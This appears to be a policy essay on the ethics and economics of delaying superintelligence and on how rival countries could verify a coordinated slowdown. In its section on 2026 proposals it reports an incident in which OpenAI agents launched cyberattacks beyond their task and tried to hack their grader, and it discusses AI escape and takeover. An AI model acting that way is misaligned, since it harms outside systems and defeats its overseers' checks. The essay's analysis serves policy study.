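In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them. He also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

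Jan Kulveit made a similar point when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. Kulveit said that people want their children to be happy, want the world to continue, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years misses much of this. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which every moral view a person finds plausible has some influence. He also said that governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, and not very much about foreigners alive today. A critic answered that governments do plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

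The dispute affects the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it much more than it affects the choice of a short delay. Suppose someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about the lives of people now alive, and thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence. The highest risk they would accept rather than never build superintelligence falls from 97% to 49%. But k for a year's delay falls only by half, so the delay still has to lower the risk by 0.30 percentage points, instead of 0.60, to be worthwhile.

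Several readers asked why Bostrom said so little about other ways of extending life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays worthwhile. Halving the world's death rate would halve k. But in the paper he doubts that medical advances made shortly before AGI would lower death rates quickly, because clinical trials take years.

People who can launch AI may also be thinking of themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors should accept more risk than is rational for humanity. Spreading safety techniques could then fail to make the world safer, because a developer who would otherwise have waited might launch.

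### Wealth against extinction

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI in consumption as well as years of life. Whether delay is good then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) describes this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling.

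Present wellbeing can already be close to the ceiling. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If γ is 2, this puts their present wellbeing at 6, and even infinite wealth could not raise it above 7. They should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (about 14%) chance of extinction to get that wealth. Ordinary growth would bring them closer to 7 anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

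In a less extreme case, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the highest risk that Jones finds acceptable when the alternative is never to use the AI. It also shows what his assumptions imply for a one-year delay when the starting risk is 20%, counting the extra year that people would live before any catastrophe.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk | Fall needed for a year's delay | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate | Fall needed for a year's delay |
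|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 0.4 points | 57% | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | None | 29% | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | None | 26.5% | 0.2 points |

"None" means that a delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve safety, because a 20% risk is worse than going without AI. Longer lives change the answer so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Escaping cancer and escaping an AI catastrophe both give a person more years of life.

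Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5, the value they consider realistic. Much of the difference from Jones arises because their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which leaves them almost nothing to gain from growth. If they consumed 50 times the minimum, the same calculation would give a limit of about 9%. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks.

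Jones finds that caring more about the distant future can raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If the same number of people were born every year and AI doubled how long they lived, the world's population would eventually double and stay at that level. Someone who gave equal weight to all those lives would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction if the alternative were never to have the longer lives. This is compatible with *Astronomical Waste*, because the same person would also wait a very long time to make the risk smaller.

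Caring only about oneself doesn't justify neglecting safety either. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that American policy analysts typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how far spending could reduce it. On average across the simulations, people who give no weight to future generations should spend about 8% of national income on reducing AI risk. In a third of the simulations they should spend nothing, usually because the risk was small or money did little to lower it.

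### Suffering and the interests of AIs

People with suffering-focused views think that preventing intense suffering matters more than creating happiness. A very large future could contain an enormous amount of suffering even if most of its inhabitants were happy, so some of these people would prefer an empty future to one with trillions more minds. For them k can be negative, since a delay postpones something bad. But suffering that AI might relieve, such as disease, would continue during the delay, which raises k.

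Some people worry most about an outcome worse than extinction. One critic of Bostrom's paper argued on LessWrong that such outcomes are typical when alignment nearly succeeds, and that powerful people with an AI that obeyed them could dominate everyone else for ever. Another reader replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did everything better than people. A third answered that some people enjoy dominating others, and that some of those with such power would be sadists.

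A delay could then do harm even if it makes extinction less likely. Suppose it lowers the chance of extinction from 15% to 10% but raises the chance of a cruel future from 1% to 1.1%, because more of the AIs that obey their owners have cruel owners. A good future becomes 4.9 percentage points more likely and a cruel one 0.1 points more likely. The delay is worthwhile only if a cruel future is less than 49 times as bad as a good future is good. Many people with suffering-focused views would put the ratio much higher.

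The cause of a delay may matter more to them than its length. If AI arrives later because governments trust each other more, its builders have less reason to design it to threaten or punish enemies. A war that destroyed chip factories would also delay AI, but the survivors might be much more vengeful when they built it. Hostility can therefore be bad on this view even when it slows AI down.

Tomasik wrote in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that competing to build a hasty AI would make countries worse off but might make the unsafe AIs better off. Someone who cares about those AIs as intelligent beings with their own preferences would regard this as a smaller loss than it first appears, and would give catastrophe some value above 0. If a world run by unsafe AIs were worth half as much as a good human future, and a year's delay reduced the value of both futures by 0.75%, the delay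 would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.4 percentage points, instead of 0.60, to break even.

Tomasik still thought that going more slowly could leave everyone better off and reduce suffering. He also assumed that the AIs would have interests that could be satisfied. If they had no experiences, or if hurried developers created many AIs that suffered, the argument would give no reason to hurry.

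### Country and political system

People who care about which country builds superintelligence have to put a value on a rival's success. Suppose the leading country is certain to finish first if it keeps going, but waiting a year while its rival continues would give the rival a 10% chance of winning. The starting risk of catastrophe is again 20%, and the loss from deaths during the delay is still 0.75%.

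| Value of the rival's success (own success = 1, catastrophe = 0) | Fall in risk needed for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 points |
| 0.8 | 2.2 points |
| 0.2 | 7.6 points |
| 0 | 9.6 points |
| −1 | No fall is enough |

If both countries wait, the rival's chances don't improve and the figure returns to 0.60 points in every row. Partiality is therefore mainly an objection to one country waiting alone. Tomasik observed that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing.

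Preferring one's own country can mean different things. In an online discussion of Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the economist James Miller quoted a scenario from his book *Singularity Rising* in which an American president admits that he would deceive China to win even if a Chinese AI would be just as safe. This president favours his own country for its own sake. Another reader thought that an AI correctly built to follow only Americans' wishes, or only Chinese people's, would be much better than one that tried to include everybody and failed. Someone who thinks this way would fear a botched AI far more than a foreign one, and would be near the top of the table.

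Others care about political freedom and would oppose a dictatorship in any country. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, compares Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent authoritarian control with the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Ord considered this about as bad as extinction. People who expect a rival's victory to lead to such a tyranny would value that victory at 0 even if they have no special attachment to their own country. By the same reasoning, they should value their own country's victory at 0 if it led to tyranny at home.

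### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI to advance faster for different reasons. Some share most of their critics' values but disagree with them about the facts. For example, someone who applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic argument to AI expects p′ to be higher than p, so no value of k above zero could justify a delay. Evidence that hurried development adds more risk than it removes should change that person's mind.

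Other accelerationists mainly want the cures and wealth sooner, which gives them a high k. They should still accept a short delay if it made AI much safer, unless they discount the future very steeply.

A small group, whom Haggstrom calls AI successionists, would welcome the replacement of humanity by AIs. For them, a world run by unaligned AIs could be worth nearly as much as a good human future. As the two get closer in value, the fall in risk needed to justify a delay grows without limit, because successionists would lose almost nothing in what others call a catastrophe. More safety research would not persuade them to wait, but they might reconsider if it turned out that the AIs replacing people would have no experiences, or miserable ones.

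### The views compared

| View | What counts | Usual verdict on delay | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future lives count equally | The number of worthwhile lives there will ever be | Wait, even for a very small fall in risk | A real chance that the pause becomes permanent, or greater danger during the wait |
| Only existing people count | How long and how well they live | Wait a few years if safety improves quickly enough | Safety work that achieves little; in the other direction, longevity medicine would justify longer waits |
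| Self-interest of someone old or very ill | Their own survival | Build soon | A treatment that does not need AGI |
| Wealth, when extra consumption quickly loses value | Consumption and years of life | Wait if AI mainly makes people richer | A low risk, or AI that greatly lengthens life |
| Suffering-focused | The amount of intense suffering | Welcome a delay that comes from better relations | A delay that makes conflict or cruelty more likely |
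| Unsafe AIs count too | The interests of people and AIs | Wait, but only for a larger fall in risk | AIs that would flourish after a takeover about as well as people would have |
| Partiality to a country or political system | Who controls the AI | Do not wait alone | A rival that also waits, or whose victory would be tolerable |
| Accelerationist, for safety | Survival and growth | Go faster | Evidence that haste raises the total risk |
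| AI successionist | Flourishing minds, human or not | Go faster | Evidence that the AIs would feel nothing or suffer |

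## How rivals could slow down together

Most of the views just compared favour waiting if rivals also wait, but some oppose waiting alone. Anthropic's policy shows how strong the pressure against waiting alone can be. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

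A company can keep a promise like this with almost no sacrifice while dangerous models are years away, but keeping it requires a large sacrifice once they are close, which is when the promise is supposed to apply. Anthropic also had a financial reason to accept the argument for dropping the promise, because it earns more by continuing. Its decision is therefore better evidence of how companies behave under competition than of whether a pause would have done harm.

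Anthropic has since taken smaller steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed the start of pretraining (the first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article that draws partly on Reuters. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

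### Choosing what to limit

Governments already use computing power to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law applies to models above 10²⁶. Neither law forbids larger models, but rivals could agree to ban training above such a threshold.

A fixed ceiling would get weaker every year. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance 2.8-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, then after two years a developer at the ceiling could build what would once have taken eight times as much. To keep capabilities level, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling by nearly two-thirds a year. They could also limit something else:

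| Limit | Advantage | Weakness | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per training run | Negotiators can write it as one number | Better algorithms get round it | Test scores keep rising although everyone complies |
| AI chips in each country | Inspectors can count chips | It restricts medical AI too, and fixes each country's share | Unexplained demand for electricity |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | It is closest to the danger itself | Somebody has to build a model before anyone can test it | Models that passed cause serious incidents |
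| Use of new models in AI research | It slows the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion | Only insiders can see it | Research speeds up without more staff or chips |

Amodei's waiting period limits the use of new models in AI research. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every four months, and a wait adds its full length to each cycle. A 14-day wait would slow the company by 10%, a 60-day wait by 33% and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

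### Making progress visible

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress can stop firms from slowing down even when they would all prefer to. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting which training runs they have started, how their unreleased models perform, and how much of their research is done by AI. California already has a similar rule, which requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

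Reports take little effort to produce and reveal few trade secrets, but the company chooses what to measure, so it can avoid reporting a dangerous ability by not testing for it. A rival would notice the omission only when the company released a model much stronger than anything in its reports.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes a stronger method he calls embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as one possible evaluator, and compares the arrangement to banking, where some supervisors work among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun by November.

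Bank supervision can also fail. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who can see a dangerous training run but cannot stop it could fail in the same way. Unlike bank supervisors, they also have to oversee thousands of AI agents, and a few people cannot read everything those agents do. They will therefore depend on automated monitoring, which the AI Security Institute has found is getting harder.

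Placing evaluators in a rival country's laboratories would be much harder than placing them in domestic ones. Anyone with enough access to rule out a secret training run could probably also learn how to copy the model, so neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's evaluators to its best laboratory. Each country could use its own evaluators and exchange findings, but then each would have to trust the other's evaluators.

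A more limited arrangement dates from the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams checked what left the factories but did not have free access to the production lines. This worked because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful. It would work less well for AI, because a model can do valuable research inside the company that built it.

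### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Chips are easier to track than software. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips outside China, and three companies supply most of their high-bandwidth memory. A register could start with the factories' records and track each chip to a data centre.

The register would start with a large gap, because nobody knows where all the existing chips are. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing capacity in China was equivalent to 660,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks, which is probably more than any training run used before 2026. China also makes its own chips, so the register would need Chinese factory records too.

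Timed signals can help confirm where a chip is. A trusted server sends a message and the chip replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Signal timing does not reveal what a chip is computing, and China may not accept the method from an American company. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few months before its announcement over fears that its chips could be tracked or switched off remotely.

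Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 660,000 H100 chips would need about 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a site with 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a share f of the chips is breaking the rules and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is:

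1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a building are in violation, inspectors who sample 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the building holds 10,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1% are in violation, they need to sample about 3,000. But sampling works only if a violation is visible on the chip itself, and it can't detect violations in undeclared buildings.

Detecting a violation is the hardest technical problem. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could rerun short parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. This would need chips whose records a government could not falsify. No rival governments have tested such a system on each other.

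Inspectors could also watch the traffic between chips, since training a large model has usually required much more communication than serving customers. This sign is becoming less reliable because developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of tasks, which can look like ordinary use, and have found ways to train across several sites with less communication.

Better algorithms weaken all these checks over time. If a secret project needs 100,000 chips today, and algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year, the same project will need only about 4,600 in three years. Physical inspection could therefore work better for an agreement that lasts a few years than for one that lasts decades, unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms.

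### Responding to cheating

Governments can respond to a violation by abandoning the agreement, matching the violation, or imposing a penalty such as cutting off chip supplies. Abandoning the agreement is the simplest threat, and it is credible if the government making it would rather race than be left behind. But a government may hesitate to end the agreement over a small breach, which makes small breaches attractive. Matching the violation removes the cheater's advantage and keeps the agreement in place, though each exchange leaves both sides with more dangerous systems. Chip sanctions hurt only a country that depends on foreign chips. States could also sabotage the offender, but they would risk war.

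Whatever the rivals choose, they have to act quickly. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the intermediate-range missile treaty, and it left the treaty in 2019. A five-year dispute would be useless when one side leads in AI by only a few months.

A hasty response to an accusation of cheating is dangerous if the accusation is wrong. If inspectors check a country every month and each check has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70%. If a second, independent check with the same error rate had to confirm each alarm, the chance would fall to about 2%. A workable agreement would therefore need a way to demand an explanation and a second inspection within days. Early signs of failure would include unresolved accusations and stockpiles of idle chips, which would let either side race as soon as the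 agreement ended.

### Giving the country that is behind a reason to join

If the United States and China slow down by the same amount, the one in front stays in front. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get an agreement that binds both countries. In exchange for the United States giving up throttling, China would agree to pace its AI development.

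The obvious way to throttle China is to tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them. Washington has to persuade Beijing that China's prospects without a deal are poor, but also that it will really ease the restrictions if they reach one. These aims conflict, because every new restriction makes a later promise to lift restrictions harder to believe. China may also be less vulnerable to some threats than it was. It was still ordering few H200 chips in November, according to the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threats to restrict high-bandwidth memory or chip-making machines would probably be more effective, since Chinese factories still lack both.

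Besides easing pressure, Washington could sell more chips for declared data centres, share safety research or medical discoveries, or accept limits that bring the two countries closer together over time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea joined and later left, because all four thought they had more to gain from nuclear weapons than from the treaty.

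Extra chips would also make China a stronger competitor if the agreement collapsed. The United States could release some after each successful inspection, so that it never risked much at once. If China signed general statements but kept refusing inspections, that would suggest it was not getting enough in return.

### What earlier arms control achieved

In *Why Military Technology Is Difficult to Restrain* (1990), the political scientist Ted Greenwood found that arms control had rarely stopped a technology that the United States wanted. For example, the United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and its 1972 arms agreements with the Soviet Union limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles, which left American missiles more vulnerable to attack.

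Some weapons bans have held. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since a 1967 treaty forbade it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, under international inspection, although Syria had kept some of its weapons secret. The ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

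Most of these successes fit Greenwood's finding, because major armies thought they could do without the banned weapons. The treaty limiting missile defences fits less well, because many American officials wanted such defences. It still lasted 30 years, partly because both governments thought an effective shield would cost too much and might provoke the other to build more missiles. The United States left in 2002, once it valued a shield more than the treaty.

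The US government clearly wants frontier AI, so history gives little reason to expect restraint unless leaders come to see the technology as dangerous to the country that builds it. Unlike most weapons, an AI system might threaten its own builder if it escaped control.

### The proposals of 2026

Employees of frontier AI companies published a statement in July 2026 supporting a slower pace. Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons he had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar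 swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The essay's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

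The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the American lead, so either China must slow down too or something must hold it back. He wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement. Keeping the controls would protect the American lead but make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown was mutual.

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

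- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must submit to testing and audits.
- They must accept embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

The first three would mostly make development more visible, and a company could comply with them and still work at close to full speed. Only the last two would directly slow development. Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Ferguson's claim that Anthropic was advocating a pause by June therefore doesn't describe the company's present position.

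The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is far more ambitious. Its slowdown would last about a decade, much longer than any country's lead, so it would need an agreement between governments. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research also used the name "Plan A" in 2025, for a future in which governments have enough political will for a strong international agreement and perhaps ten years of slower development. His other plans assume less political will and allow less time. At the lowest level, a company does only what a handful of its own staff can achieve.

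A longer delay needs better verification, because hidden projects get cheaper every year. Someone who doubts that inspections can work for a decade might still support the delay of a year or two that Amodei proposes. But if alignment takes ten years to solve, as the AI Futures Project's proposal allows for, the shorter plan might only postpone the danger.

### Objections from Washington, Beijing and competitors

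The heads of OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown at about the same time as Amodei, and President Trump rejected the idea within days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the warnings were exaggerated and came from "negative forces" (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump presented the campaign to slow AI as a conspiracy that benefits China, that Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

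Trump and the Chinese media were in effect objecting to different agreements. An agreement that slowed only American companies would let China catch up, as Trump fears. One that slowed both countries from where they are now would make the American lead last longer, as Chinese commentators fear. An agreement acceptable to both sides would have to bind both countries and still let China narrow the gap, perhaps in civilian uses of AI rather than in the power of its models. Some American officials would reject that too, because they think any narrowing of the gap is dangerous.

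Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that some of Trump's allies dismissed the companies' concerns as self-serving. This suspicion has a real basis. Companies that agree to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A large company can also afford evaluators, audits and lawyers more easily than a new one.

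But the effect depends on the rule. A limit that applies only to the most capable models slows the leaders and gives smaller companies a chance to catch up, while a limit on each company's total computing power, set in proportion to what it already has, would protect the leaders. Lawmakers could exempt small developers until they approached the frontier, and have a public body choose the evaluators so that established companies could not use them against newcomers.

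American law may become easier to change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may be unenthusiastic. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress rarely reaches the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

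### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but neither has agreed to limit its developers' computing power, capabilities or speed.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In September 2026, the two countries held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

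The summit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the two governments agreed on anything about superintelligence in the usual sense. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same two arrangements but uses only the term "AI".

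An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. But Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

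Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Shared testing methods could later help both sides agree on what counts as a dangerous model, and any limit on capabilities would require that agreement.

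After the meeting Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations intended to control and suppress the technology. Three days before the meeting, his administration had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

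Bessent was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would be broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

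Keeping people involved in military decisions might reduce the danger of a "flash war", if they have enough time and information to reject the machine's recommendations. This would not slow frontier AI development, because a company could develop a far more capable model without putting it in charge of a weapon. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether an officer made a decision or merely approved the machine's.

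China has left room for a wider agreement. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that foreign minister Wang Yi called in October for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards". His statement does not commit China to anything, and the rules could cover how people use AI rather than how fast companies develop it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed there on which incidents each country must report and how soon, outsiders could begin to judge whether either government keeps even a modest promise about AI.
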